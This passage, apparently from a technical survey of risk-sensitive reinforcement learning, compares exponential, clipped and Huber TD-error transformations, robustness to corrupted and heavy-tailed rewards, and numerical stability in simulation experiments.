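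Their conditions on the step sizes address the problem that slowed the cautious agent in the table above. For the algorithm with two estimates, the slower step size is a constant divided by n. The constant must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, whereas the 1/N schedule corresponds to a constant of 1. For the algorithm that learns Z directly, the right constant depends on how often the agent visits its least-visited state-action pair, which is not known in advance. Taking larger steps and averaging all the tables produced so far removes this dependence. The proof for the averaged table assumes that every state has a single best action.

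*Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) covers undiscounted tasks that never end. The agent again has to divide out Z's long-run growth rate. If it tosses the coin at every step with β = −0.1, that rate is 0.684, which corresponds to a risk-adjusted reward of 3.80 per step. With many states, the growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, and the relative values of the states form the corresponding eigenvector. Power iteration, a classical method, finds both by repeatedly applying the matrix to a vector and rescaling the result. When the agent also chooses actions, the matrix becomes a nonlinear map, but the same procedure works.

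The agent does not know the matrix, so it estimates each multiplication from a batch of experience. Sampling adds noise to each entry of the result. The convergence of power iteration concerns the ratios between entries, and a little noise can change those ratios greatly if an entry is close to zero. Most of the proof therefore shows that the entries rarely get too small.

To reach an error of size e, the agent needs about 1/e² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and it can collect them along a single trajectory. The result requires that every policy can reach all states and that the agent always has some chance of staying in its current state. It also covers linear features, with the same restriction to groups of states that Guin and colleagues need, but the error is then measured relative to the best solution those groups allow. The constants depend on how many steps it takes before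 every state's value influences every other's. Mirza and colleagues warn that, in the worst case for Q-learning, their bound on this number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Regret, and why caution needs so much data

These rates describe how close the estimates are to the solution. Regret instead measures how much the agent loses while it learns. It is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes. If regret grows like √K over K episodes, the average loss per episode falls like 1/√K.

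Fei and colleagues proved such bounds for the entropic criterion, in tasks with episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their 2020 regret bound is proportional to √K but also contains a factor that grows like exp(3|β|H²). With |β| = 0.1 and H = 100, that factor has more than 1,300 digits. Their 2021 analysis used exponentiated values throughout and reduced this factor to about exp(|β|H), which is 22,000 in the same example. They also proved that no algorithm whose regret grows like √K can avoid an exponential dependence on |β| and H.

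A simple choice shows where this dependence comes from. Suppose that an agent with β = −0.1 can have a sure total of 100, or a gamble that pays 100 except for a 1 in 22,000 chance of paying nothing. The average of exp(βX) for the gamble is about 2e⁻¹⁰, so its entropic value is

100 − 10 log 2 ≈ 93.1.

The agent should clearly prefer the sure 100. But it would need to try the gamble about 22,000 times, on average, to see one failure, and until then the two options look identical. If the total at stake doubles to 200, a failure with a chance of 1 in 490 million lowers the value by the same 6.9.

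The difficulty comes from the exponential criterion, which gives weight to events the agent will almost never see, so a better update rule cannot remove it. A two-slope agent with κ = 0.5 values the gamble for 100 at about 99.99, so it loses almost nothing by overlooking the rare failure. If |β|H is around 1, however, the exponential factor is below 3 and caution makes learning only modestly harder.

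### Deep networks

None of these proofs covers deep neural networks, which most current applications use. In a table, updating one state changes only that state's value. With linear features, the update also changes the values of other states, in a way that the features determine in advance. In a network, the update changes the values of many states in a way that depends on the current weights.

For the discounted exponential criterion, Naskar and colleagues leave even linear features to future work. Mirza and colleagues list nonlinear approximation and rates for actor-critic methods among the open problems. Udovichenko and colleagues' result on the Itakura-Saito loss identifies the values that minimise the loss, but it does not show that training a network will find them. Standard Q-learning with networks has no general guarantee either, so transforming the errors is only part of the difficulty.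 Experiments have to establish whether a particular network learns stably, and in simulations some networks with exponential criteria are unstable.

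## Theory and simulation: transformations that limit the effect of outliers

A single very large TD error can undo thousands of ordinary updates, as the payoff of −95 did for the agent with an exponential f. An f that flattens out can prevent this. Clipping leaves errors between −c and c unchanged and replaces larger ones with c or −c. Minimising the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, gives the same update, because the slope of that loss is the clipped error. The slope of the absolute error is 1 or −1, so an agent that minimises it uses only the sign of δ.

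The table shows how far one update moves the estimate when α = 0.1.

| Transformation | δ = −100 | δ = −1,000 | δ = +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −10 | −100 | +10 |
| Two slopes, κ = 0.5 | −15 | −150 | +5 |
| Exponential, β = −0.1 | about −22,000 | about −3·10⁴³ | +1 |
| Clipped at 5, or Huber | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sign only | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Clipping errors slows learning. If a payoff is always −100 and the estimate starts at 0, an agent that clips its errors at 5 needs 190 updates to reach −95, while the standard agent needs 29. The clipped agent's estimate still converges to −100, because every error is negative until then. If the agent clipped its rewards at 5 instead, its estimate would converge to −5.

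### A loss with a 1% chance

Suppose that a gamble loses 100 with probability 1% and otherwise pays nothing, so its mean is −1. Write the agent's estimate as −a. With errors clipped at 5, the agent moves up in proportion to a after 99% of draws and down in proportion to 5 after the others. These balance when

0.99a = 0.01·5, which gives a ≈ 0.05.

The earlier formula for two-outcome gambles gives a value of about −2.94 for the two-slope rule with κ = 0.5. The entropic value at β = −0.1 is −10 log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰) ≈ −54. The next table adds a loss ten times as large, and a gain of 100 with the same 1% chance.

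| Transformation | 1% chance of −100 | 1% chance of −1,000 | 1% chance of +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | −10 | 1 |
| Two slopes, κ = 0.5 | −2.94 | −29.4 | 0.34 |
| Exponential, β = −0.1 | −54 | −954 | 0.10 |
| Clipped at 5, or Huber | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sign only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the loss does not appear in the equation for the clipped agent, so a loss of a million would also give −0.05. This makes the agent resistant to outliers but also nearly indifferent to rare disasters. To limit the effect of outliers, f must stop growing, and then an improbable disaster cannot matter in proportion to its size. Adding risk aversion to a clipped rule helps little. If the agent clips its errors at 5 and then applies the two slopes with κ = 0.5, it values the gamble at −0.15, which is still far above the mean.

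Clipping positive and negative errors at the same threshold is risk-neutral for the fair coin, where clipping at 5 gives a value of 5. It is not risk-neutral for skewed outcomes, because it cuts off more on one side than on the other. The clipped agent would choose the 1% chance of losing 100 over a sure loss of 0.5, which is risk-seeking, and a sure gain of 0.5 over the 1% chance of winning 100, which is risk-averse. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (2026) gives the second gamble as an example, with a threshold of 1, and finds a value of 1/99 instead of 1. The safe option in that example gives a reward of 2, so the wrong value does not change the choice.

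An agent that clips only positive errors would again value the rare loss at −1 and keep the low value for the rare gain. It would be cautious, but a faulty reading of −100 would affect it as much as it affects the standard agent.

The threshold also has to suit the scale of the rewards, because a low threshold makes the agent learn something close to the median. If the agent clips errors at 1, the coin's errors cancel at every estimate between 1 and 9, so the gamble has no definite value. Raising the chance of winning 10 from 49% to 51% moves the value from 0.96 to 9.04.

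### Faulty readings and real losses

Whether −0.05 is a good estimate depends on where the −100 came from. If it was a sensor error, the gamble is worth 0, so the clipped agent is off by only 0.05 and the standard agent by 1. If the loss is real, the clipped agent underestimates the expected loss by 95%.

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, analysed faulty rewards using a model from Huber's work in statistics, in which an adversary replaces the true reward with any value it chooses, with a small probability ε. They proved that for any ε above zero, the adversary can make standard TD learning converge to any values that the features can represent. In the coin gamble with ε = 0.001, a false payoff of −1,995 lowers the agent's value for the gamble from 5 to 3, so the agent takes the sure 4. An agent that clips its errors at 5 would value the gamble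 at 4.99, however low the false payoff was.

One TD algorithm limits the effect of false rewards by taking a median of averages instead of clipping individual errors. It selects widely spaced rewards from the whole history, so that they are almost independent, and multiplies them by the state's features. It then divides the results into buckets, averages each bucket and uses the median of the averages in the TD update in place of the latest reward. One false reward can spoil only one bucket's average. If the estimate is implausibly large, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The mean squared error after T updates is at most about 1/T plus a term proportional to ε, and neither term depends on the size of the false rewards.

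Unlike a clipped estimate, the median of averages is also close to the mean for skewed rewards when the buckets are large. But the number of buckets has to be at least 12 times the expected number of false rewards, which limits their size. If ε = 0.0001, a bucket can hold about 830 rewards, and the estimate for the 1% loss is about −0.96. If ε = 0.01, a bucket can hold at most eight. Most buckets then contain no loss, so the estimate is 0, and an agent prepared for faults in 1% of its data ignores a real loss that has a 1% chance.

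No algorithm can avoid this. If a gamble always pays 0 but a faulty sensor reads −100 in 1% of cases, the data are the same as from a faultless sensor and a gamble that really loses 100 with probability 1%. The true means are 0 and −1, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Maity and Mitra proved more generally that, with probability at least one half, the error is at least a constant times ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ρ is the largest standard deviation that true rewards can have. For the gamble with the real loss, ρ√ε is 0.995, close to the gap of 1 between the two means.

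Maity and Mitra extended the analysis to Q-learning in a second paper, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025). The agent keeps the rewards for each state and action separately and averages them after cutting off the extremes. Its error is about 1/√T plus a term proportional to √ε, and they showed that the √ε term is again unavoidable. One version of the algorithm works without prior knowledge of the mean or variance of the rewards. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows for false observations of the state. Its algorithm clips the reward estimates from each batch.

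These methods protect an estimate of the mean, so a risk-averse update can't simply use their output as its reward. Replacing each reward with a robust average removes the variation that the two-slope rule responds to, and an agent with κ = 0.5 would then value the real 1% loss at about −1 instead of −2.94. A designer who wants both robustness to outliers and risk aversion needs information other than the size of the reward, such as a second sensor or physical limits on possible readings.

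### Heavy-tailed rewards

Some rewards have infinite variance even when sensors are perfect. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023), in *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the running times of search algorithms and transmission times in wireless networks as examples. They assume only that the average of |r|^(1+p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1. The variance is finite at p = 1 but may be infinite for smaller p. The mean, which the agent should learn, exists in either case.

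Their agent estimates values with linear features φ(s) whose length is at most 1. An ordinary update adds a multiple of g = δφ(s) to the weights, but the agent skips this update when the length of g exceeds a threshold b. The paper calls this clipping, but the transformed error drops to zero beyond the threshold instead of staying at its limit. After each update, the agent moves the weights back into a ball of fixed radius if they have left it. Its final answer is the average of the weights over all steps.

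Skipping large updates introduces bias, but it keeps the remaining updates from varying too much. Let u be a bound on the average of |g|^(1+p), where |g| is the length of g. When |g| exceeds b, it is less than |g|^(1+p)/b^p, so

average size of the skipped part ≤ u/b^p.

When |g| is at most b, its square is at most b^(1−p)|g|^(1+p), so

average square of the retained part ≤ u·b^(1−p).

Raising the threshold b lowers the first bound but, if p is below 1, raises the second. Cayci and Eryilmaz therefore increase b during learning. They set b to (ut)^(1/(1+p)) at step t and use a step size proportional to (uT)^(−1/(1+p)), so the bias and the variability shrink at the same rate. The mean squared error after T updates is then at most proportional to T^(−p/(1+p)).

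The rate improves to T^(−p), up to a logarithm at p = 1, if no feature is redundant. The threshold can then be b = t, which requires no knowledge of p or u. To reach a mean squared error of e, the agent needs on the order of e^(−1/p) samples without redundant features and e^(−1−1/p) in general. They also used the method as the critic in an actor-critic algorithm. That algorithm needs about e^(−4−2/p) samples to find a policy whose value is within e of the best, provided its data cover the situations that the best policy would encounter. The next table shows the factor by which the data must grow to halve each error bound.

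| p | Squared error, no redundant features | Squared error, in general | Gap to the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 11 | 512 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 64 | 16,384 |

The bounds assume that the features can represent the true values exactly. If they can't, some error remains however much data the agent has. The basic results also assume independent samples. A separate bound for a single stream of experience has an extra term that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting point fades.

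The simulations compared this method with standard TD learning on the same sequences of states and rewards, with γ = 0.9. The rewards contained noise from a Pareto distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−k), where k is the tail index. In a task with 64 states, four features and a tail index of 1.4, the average error of standard TD learning grew because of a few runs with enormous errors, even though that agent also averaged its weights and kept them in the ball. The robust version converged. Two larger tasks had 256 states and a tail index of 1.2, one with random transitions and one in which the agent wandered around a circle. Standard TD learning again failed in many runs, while the robust version did well consistently. The experiments only estimated the values of a fixed policy, so they do not show how much the actor-critic algorithm gains.

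A growing threshold solves the problem that a fixed clip has with the 1% loss. With b = t and a single feature equal to 1, the agent ignores the loss for roughly the first hundred steps, then counts it in full, and its estimate converges to −1. The threshold also has to grow when the agent skips updates. With a fixed threshold of 5, an agent with an estimate of −98 would accept the losses, which give errors of −2, skip the zeros, which give errors of +98, and settle at −100. But once the threshold exceeds the size of a recurring fault, the agent counts the fault in full too, so the method suits heavy tails better than persistent bad data.

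Updates can converge without clipping even when the variance is infinite. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026) proved this for a broad class of updates in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, and showed that the expected error falls like k^(−p/(1+p)) after k updates. *Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) also notes that such convergence is possible. The result of Chandak and colleagues assumes independent noise and a suitable schedule of shrinking steps. They tested it on optimisation and games rather than TD learning, but it does apply to an agent that estimates the mean of a single gamble.

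This doesn't contradict the simulations of Cayci and Eryilmaz, who measured the average squared error. If one reward has infinite variance, an unclipped estimate also has infinite variance after any number of updates, unless something else limits it, though a typical run may still be accurate. In the optimisation experiments of Chandak and colleagues, single runs showed sudden spikes, and the average error over 1,000 runs was closer to the 90th percentile than to the median.

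Clipping mainly protects against runs with unusually large errors. Suppose the tail index is 1.4 and a designer wants an error guarantee that fails in one run in 10,000 instead of one in 100. For a plain running average, the squared error that the guarantee must allow grows by a factor of about 720. The corresponding bound for the robust algorithm grows by about 13% if the designer sets the threshold and step size for the stricter guarantee.

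Liu, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, treat heavy tails and false rewards together. They use a smooth version of the clipped error,

f(δ) = δ/√(1 + (δ/τ)²),

which is nearly linear for errors much smaller than τ and levels off at ±τ. Their agent scales its updates using an estimate of how the average transformed error changes with the weights, so it has no step size to tune. The threshold τ grows with the number of samples n. Their error bound includes one term for false rewards, which grows in proportion to τ, and another for the bias of the Huber loss, which shrinks as τ grows.

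If the threshold τ grows like n^b and the true rewards have a finite third moment, the bias is about n^(−2b), and the estimate converges to the right answer as long as the number of false rewards grows more slowly than n^(1−b). With a slower-growing threshold, the estimate tolerates more false rewards but takes longer to give real extremes their full weight. At any of these growth rates, the fraction of false rewards has to shrink to zero, so a sensor that fails 1% of the time forever violates the condition.

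### Absolute errors and Huber losses for value functions

In *Least absolute policy iteration for robust value function approximation*, Sugiyama, Hachiya and Kashima (2009) modified least-squares policy iteration, which robotics researchers use because it is computationally efficient. The original method alternates between fitting values to a batch of data and improving the policy. Because it minimises squared errors, a few outliers among the rewards can distort the fit. They minimised absolute errors instead. With linear features, this is a linear programme that minimises the sum of bounds t₁, t₂, … subject to each error lying between −tᵢ and tᵢ. Standard software solves such problems quickly, so the method stays efficient. They demonstrated it on simulated robot-control tasks and published a journal version, *Least Absolute Policy Iteration*, in 2010.

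If noise in the rewards is symmetric, its median equals its mean, and the absolute error protects against outliers without introducing bias. If the rewards are skewed, it does introduce bias. For example, the method would value the 1% loss at 0, so a robot that learned this way could ignore a small chance of breaking its arm.

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) shows how to use the Huber loss without this bias. Most deep reinforcement-learning programs that use this loss apply it to each sampled TD error, but the paper applies it to the average TD error in each state, called the Bellman error. When a table stores a separate value for each state, the correct expected values make every Bellman error zero, so the squared, absolute and Huber losses all have the same solution, in which the 1% loss is worth −1.

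The effect of clipping on the agent's attitude to risk depends on whether the agent clips before or after averaging. To average first, the agent learns a second function h(s), which estimates the average TD error in state s, and clips h(s) instead of δ. The resulting loss does not make the agent averse or insensitive to risk. It affects the solution only when the features cannot represent the correct values, in which case it determines how much accuracy the agent gives up in some states to reduce a large error in another.

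Patterson and colleagues compared the solutions under the squared and Huber losses on several small tasks. In a two-state task where both states shared a single feature, the squared loss gave a value error about 20 times that of the Huber loss. The Huber loss was slightly better in a task where the agent had a 1% chance of ending the episode immediately with a reward of −1,000 and otherwise entered a random walk. If the agent had stored its values in a table and clipped each sampled error at ±1, the −1,000 reward would have lowered the starting state's value by about 0.01 instead of about 10. The squared loss was somewhat better on two ordinary random walks.

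When h and the value function use the same features, the Huber solution is identical to the standard TD solution, and clipping affects only how the agent learns it. The benefit in that setting is more stable learning. In tests with 16 step sizes and 100 runs for each, the Huber versions often worked over a wider range of step sizes.

They motivate robust losses with a task in which the agent walks along a cliff. It needs to know that stepping over the edge is worse than walking on, but not exactly how much worse. That is reasonable if the fall is certain. But if a path carries a 1% chance of a fall, the agent has to know how bad the fall is to decide whether to take it.

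Many deep reinforcement-learning programs replay stored transitions with large errors more often, which changes the effect of a Huber loss. For the 1% loss at an estimate of −1, the errors are −99 and +1. If the agent clips errors at 1 but replays each transition in proportion to the size of its unclipped error, the rare loss has a weight of 0.01·99 = 0.99 and the zeros have a weight of 0.99·1 = 0.99, so the updates cancel and the agent learns the mean. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Huber loss to remove the bias that such replay causes with a squared loss. The learned value depends on both f and the replay frequencies, so an analysis of f alone can be misleading.

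Huber losses have a mixed record in deep networks. Patterson and colleagues report that clipping TD errors stabilized learning in some early experiments but gave inconsistent results in later tests on a wider set of tasks. *Policy as Data* (2026) used Atari games and simulated robots to compare four losses for predicting how much better an action is than the policy's average. The Huber loss did worse than limiting how far each prediction could move. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Huber loss and rescaled costs reduced the peaks in the TD error in a control task, but the controller still failed to converge, even with a smoothed policy for computing targets.

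### Clipping the error and clipping the gradient

Many programs clip the whole gradient, the vector of changes to all the weights, instead of the TD error. With linear features and one sample at a time, the gradient is δφ(s), so limiting its length to c is the same as clipping δ at c divided by the length of φ(s). This makes the limit on δ tighter in states with larger feature vectors, even if the rewards there are no less reliable.

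*When Momentum Helps Polyak--Ruppert Averaging* (2026) describes gradient clipping in ordinary regression as equivalent to using a Huber loss whose threshold depends on the features. For more general models, clipped gradients usually do not minimise any loss. One can still define the solution as the point where the average clipped gradient is zero, much as E[f(X − m)] = 0 defines the value m for a transformed error.

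With batches, clipping the average error can give a very different estimate from clipping each error. Suppose the agent averages 100 draws of the 1% loss before each update, and its estimate is −1. A batch with k losses has an average error of 1 − k. Clipping this average at 5 affects only batches with seven or more losses, which occur less than once in 10,000 batches, so the estimate stays close to −1. Clipping each error at 5 before averaging gives an estimate of −0.05. Gradient clipping on large batches is therefore much less likely to remove most of a rare loss's effect on the estimate. But when one outlier triggers it, it shrinks the entire update, including the parts that come from ordinary samples.

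Some programs limit both the TD errors and the gradients. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) clips each TD error to keep extreme values from destabilising an auxiliary network, and separately limits the gradient norm for each network.

### Bad data and changed environments

The word "robust" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) calls a value robust if it is the expected return under the worst transition probabilities in some set around the true ones. The concern is that, even if the data are accurate, the environment may differ from the one that produced them, for example because a robot leaves the simulator or a road becomes icy.

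A policy can be robust to a more dangerous environment but sensitive to false readings, or the reverse. The two-slope agent with κ = 0.5 values the 1% loss at −2.94, which would be the mean if the loss had a probability of 2.94%. It is prepared for an environment where the loss is almost three times as likely, but false readings of −100 would distort its estimate more than the standard agent's. The clipped agent's value of −0.05 would be the mean if the probability were 0.05%. False readings hardly affect this agent, but it acts as if the loss were 20 times rarer than in its data.

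## Simulation experiments: risk-averse and risk-seeking policies, and numerical stability

In the simplest simulation of a transformed update, which has no network or actions, Delétang and colleagues applied their sigmoid rule to random numbers from a standard Gaussian and from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2. They used five values of β from −4 to 4, with ten runs of 4,000 samples for each.

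With Gaussian data, the estimates settled around the entropic value. When β was far from zero, they approached it more slowly but fluctuated less. With uniform data, they settled around a different value unless β was zero. At β = −4, the fixed-point equation gives about −1.62, while the entropic value is −1.31, so the rule is more cautious than intended. The estimates still rose with β, which means a designer can use β to make an agent more or less cautious even when the rule doesn't learn the exact entropic value.

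### Routes past water and the price of certainty

Delétang and colleagues then trained R2D2, a deep Q-learning system, to cross a small grid. The agent had 25 steps to reach a reward of 1, and it lost 1 for every step in water. At each step, wind had a 50% chance of pushing it one square in a random direction. To apply the sigmoid rule, they multiplied the usual loss for each sample by 2S(δ) and treated this factor as a constant when computing the gradient.

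Agents were trained at β = −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and each policy was run for 1,000 episodes. The share of time spent in the water rose with β. The most risk-averse agent (β = −0.8) took the longest route, the risk-neutral agent took a middle route, and the risk-seeking agents walked beside the water. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return. The most risk-averse agent entered the water least but did not always reach the goal, which lowered its return.

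A thousand episodes are enough to measure a policy accurately, but Delétang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this task, so it is unclear how much the policy would change if the agent were trained again. Chance is unlikely to explain the steady trend across the five settings, but it could explain small differences between neighbouring values of β.

Another experiment measured how much expected payoff agents would give up for certainty. In each episode, an agent chose 20 times between an option with a fixed payoff and one with a Gaussian payoff of variance ½. The fixed payoff and the Gaussian mean changed between episodes, so the agent had to learn them each time. The agent used a network with memory, trained on many such episodes. If it knew the Gaussian mean μ, the entropic value of one draw would be μ + β/4, so at β = −1 it should accept a fixed payoff up to 0.25 below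 μ.

The researchers recorded the final choice in each episode, using 30 random seeds for every combination of payoffs. As β rose from −1 to 1, the point at which agents were indifferent moved in the expected direction. But the two risk-averse agents also had a large region of mixed choices that seemed to depend only on the risky option's mean. Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation, though they suggested that risk-averse agents treat the environment as an adversary, against which unpredictable choices can be best. However, they also mention that R2D2 always picks the action with the highest value, so it can vary its choice only if it has seen different rewards. The mixture may therefore come from differences in what the agents had experienced by the last round.

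The agent with β = 0 was also slightly risk-averse, which the paper attributes to noisy exploration during training. Because the risky option's mean is redrawn in every episode, some of the errors arise because the agent does not know that mean, so the premium reflects more than aversion to the option's variance.

### Why exponentiated values overflow

The 32-bit floating-point format common in deep learning can hold numbers up to about 3.4·10³⁸, or e^88.7. If an agent stores Z = exp(βV), Z exceeds this limit once βV passes 88.7. With a negative β, this can happen at ordinary values of V such as −100. When βV is very negative, Z rounds to zero.

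Granados and Pacheco demonstrated both problems in CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They trained critics to predict Z by minimising squared errors, with β at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1, and compared them with an ordinary deep Q-network over 200,000 steps. The predictions and gradients were almost zero for negative β and orders of magnitude larger than in the ordinary network for positive β, where the gradients exploded. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

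CartPole is a useful test because its physics is deterministic, so every β should lead to the same values and risk attitude cannot explain the failures. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a state can have a value of almost 100. At β = 1, Z is then about 3·10⁴³, which is too large for the 32-bit format. At β = −1, it is about 4·10⁻⁴⁴, which the format can store only with very little precision.

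Training can fail even when all the numbers are within floating-point range. Suppose β = −0.1 and the network's output is too high by 0.001. For a state worth 10, the correct output is 0.368, and the error changes the implied value by only 0.03. For a state worth 99, the correct output is 0.00005, and the same error lowers the implied value to 69. If the output for that second state is instead too low by 0.001, it is negative and has no logarithm. All of these errors add very little to the squared loss, so training does little to correct them, even when they greatly change the implied value or leave it undefined.

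The convergence proofs assume exact arithmetic, so none of this contradicts them. In the example by Thoppe and colleagues with a state worth −100, setting β = −1 would give that state an exponentiated value of about 2·10⁴⁸. Their convergence theorem would still hold, but a program using 32-bit numbers could not store the answer. The sigmoid rule can also settle at a badly wrong value without overflow. Using 64-bit numbers raises the limit to about e^709, which makes overflow less likely but leaves the gradients just as unequal.

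A second experiment by Granados and Pacheco used a table instead of a network. The agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid beside a cliff, with a 20% chance of moving in a random direction. Each move gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −10 and ended the episode. After 50,000 episodes with γ = 0.85, agents with negative β took longer routes away from the cliff, and agents with positive β walked along its edge. But at β = −10, the values exploded and the agent could not reach its destination.

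They describe this as a numerical instability, but other causes may have contributed. A fall gives an exponentiated target of e¹⁰⁰, which fits in a 64-bit floating-point number. Even with exact arithmetic, at a step size of 0.1, a single fall would lower the estimated value of an action to about −9.8, and each later success could raise it by only about 0.01. The agent's caution may also be partly correct under its criterion. If it never reaches the goal, its discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7, less than the cost of a fall. At β = −10, even a very small chance of falling could make it prefer to stay where it is.

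### Logarithms, normalising and clipping

Granados and Pacheco's remedy starts by making the network output the logarithm of Z, which is βV. The outputs then have moderate sizes, and Z is always positive. But the loss still compares exponentiated values, so its gradient contains exponentials. In terms of V and the TD error, the gradient is proportional to

exp(2βV)·(exp(βδ) − 1).

The second factor is, up to a constant, the exponential transformation from the earlier theory. The first factor depends only on the value V. At V = 99, it is about 4·10⁸ for β = 0.1 and about 2.5·10⁻⁹ for β = −0.1.

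To control these sizes, they rewrite the gradient as a factor between −1 and 1 multiplied by a single exponential. For negative β, the exponent is

β(V + min(V, target)),

so outcomes below the estimate get more weight than equally large ones above it. In each batch of samples, they subtract the smallest exponent from all the others. (For positive β, they subtract the largest.) They then clip what remains, to between −5 and 5 in the robot tasks. With negative β, the weights therefore lie between 1 and e⁵ ≈ 148.

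With these changes, the critic learned an optimal policy in CartPole at all four values of β. Its value estimates, once divided by β, were close to those of the ordinary Q-network, as they should be in a deterministic task.

However, clipping can also remove the risk aversion. Suppose β = −0.1 and every batch contains the coin gamble and a state worth 50. The state's exponent is about −10. At an estimate of 5, the gamble's exponents are −1 for a win and −0.5 for a loss. Subtracting −10 raises them to 9 and 9.5, and clipping reduces both to 5. Wins and losses now have equal weight, and the remaining factor treats positive and negative errors of the same size equally, so the agent values the gamble at 5 instead of 3.80. This happens to low-valued states when values in a batch differ by more than about 2.5/|β|. That difference is 1,000 at β = −0.0025, the smallest risk aversion used in the robot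 tasks, and 50 at β = −0.05.

The Itakura-Saito loss needs no such normalising, because it depends only on δ. Udovichenko and colleagues tested it on financial tasks, with five runs for each loss. In the simplest task, an agent traded a stock whose price changes were independent Gaussians with mean μ and variance σ². Holding a shares for one period has an entropic value of

aμ − ½|β|a²σ²,

so the best holding is μ/(|β|σ²). Since the exact answer is known, it is possible to measure the error in the learned values directly. The Itakura-Saito loss, the sigmoid rule's loss and the squared loss on exponentiated values all did about equally well. When they added a final reward that made the return non-Gaussian, the sigmoid rule learned the wrong values, as the theory predicts.

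A third task was to hedge a call option, a contract that pays out if a stock ends above a set price. At β = −10, all five runs with the squared exponential loss failed, while training with the other two losses succeeded. The results with those two losses also approached the option's known price as β approached zero. With strong risk aversion, the Itakura-Saito results varied less between runs than those of the sigmoid rule. The risk-averse version of this task has no exact solution, so the results show that training was stable but not that the learned values are correct.

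Even with the Itakura-Saito loss, Udovichenko and colleagues clipped individual gradient values at 1 and the gradient's length at 10 in the financial tasks. The loss remains sensitive to large negative errors, and clipping limits their effect. Granados and Pacheco did not include this loss in their comparisons, so the two remedies have not been tested directly against each other.

### Simulated robots and noisy regions

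To test whether their stabilised critic produced the intended policies, Granados and Pacheco combined it with TD3, an actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. The first task was a pendulum on a cart. When the cart was to the right of a certain point, they added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to the reward. This noise is equivalent to losing 0.5 per step at β = −1 and gaining 0.5 per step at β = 1.

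In five runs per setting, the risk-averse agents avoided the noisy region and the risk-seeking agents preferred it, while both earned high returns. Agents trained with the actor-critic method of Noorani and colleagues, which learns Z directly, earned low returns and showed no clear attitude to risk. Noorani and colleagues used β = −0.001 and β = 0.005 in their own pendulum experiments, so the comparison shows that their method breaks down at values of β 200 to 1,000 times larger, but not that it fails at the values they recommend.

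The main comparison used three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, with ten runs for each method. Granados and Pacheco changed the rewards so that a robot could earn as much by moving left as by moving right. They added noise on one side, with a standard deviation of 10 for Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 7 for Ant, and gave the agent its position as an input. The competing methods were that of Noorani and colleagues, one that penalises the variance of rewards, and one that penalises the Gini deviation, another measure of spread.

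The stabilised method spent little time in the noisy regions and earned returns comparable to its competitors'. It did better than Noorani and colleagues' method on every task. Its final performance was similar overall to the variance-penalising method's, but better on Ant, the most complex robot.

These results support the claim that the repair makes exponential criteria usable with larger networks, but they are weaker evidence about risk sensitivity. The noise has a mean of zero and the robot can earn the same reward by going the other way, so avoiding risk does not lower its expected reward. The tasks therefore do not test whether a robot would give up expected reward to avoid risk, as an agent does when it chooses a sure 4 over the coin gamble and loses 1 in expected payoff. The noise is also Gaussian, so only its variance matters, and the tasks do not show how the agents handle rare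 disasters. All the competitors were risk-averse, so the results do not show how often a risk-neutral robot would have avoided the noisy side anyway.

Another difficulty is the choice of β, which Granados and Pacheco picked from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025 for their own method, and from −1, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.01 for the method of Noorani and colleagues. The second list leaves out the small values that had worked for that method before. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that β needs tuning for each task and that their changes may not stabilise training in every setting.

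### Policies in changed environments

A robot trained in a simulator may have to work in a world with slightly different physics. The adversary in the entropic measure suggests why caution could help. For negative β, the duality formula implies that the expected return under any changed probabilities q is at least

m − KL(q, p)/|β|,

where m is the entropic value under the original probabilities p. For the coin gamble at β = −0.1, m is 3.80. If the chance of winning drops to 40%, the divergence is 0.020, and the bound guarantees an average of at least 3.60. The actual average is 4.

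Noorani and colleagues used this inequality to limit the probability of a low return in a changed environment. They then tested trained policies under changed physics. In CartPole, they trained agents with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them at lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, they trained with a first link of length 1 and tested at lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. Each comparison used ten runs of training and testing, and they measured the average return and the average of the worst tenth of returns.

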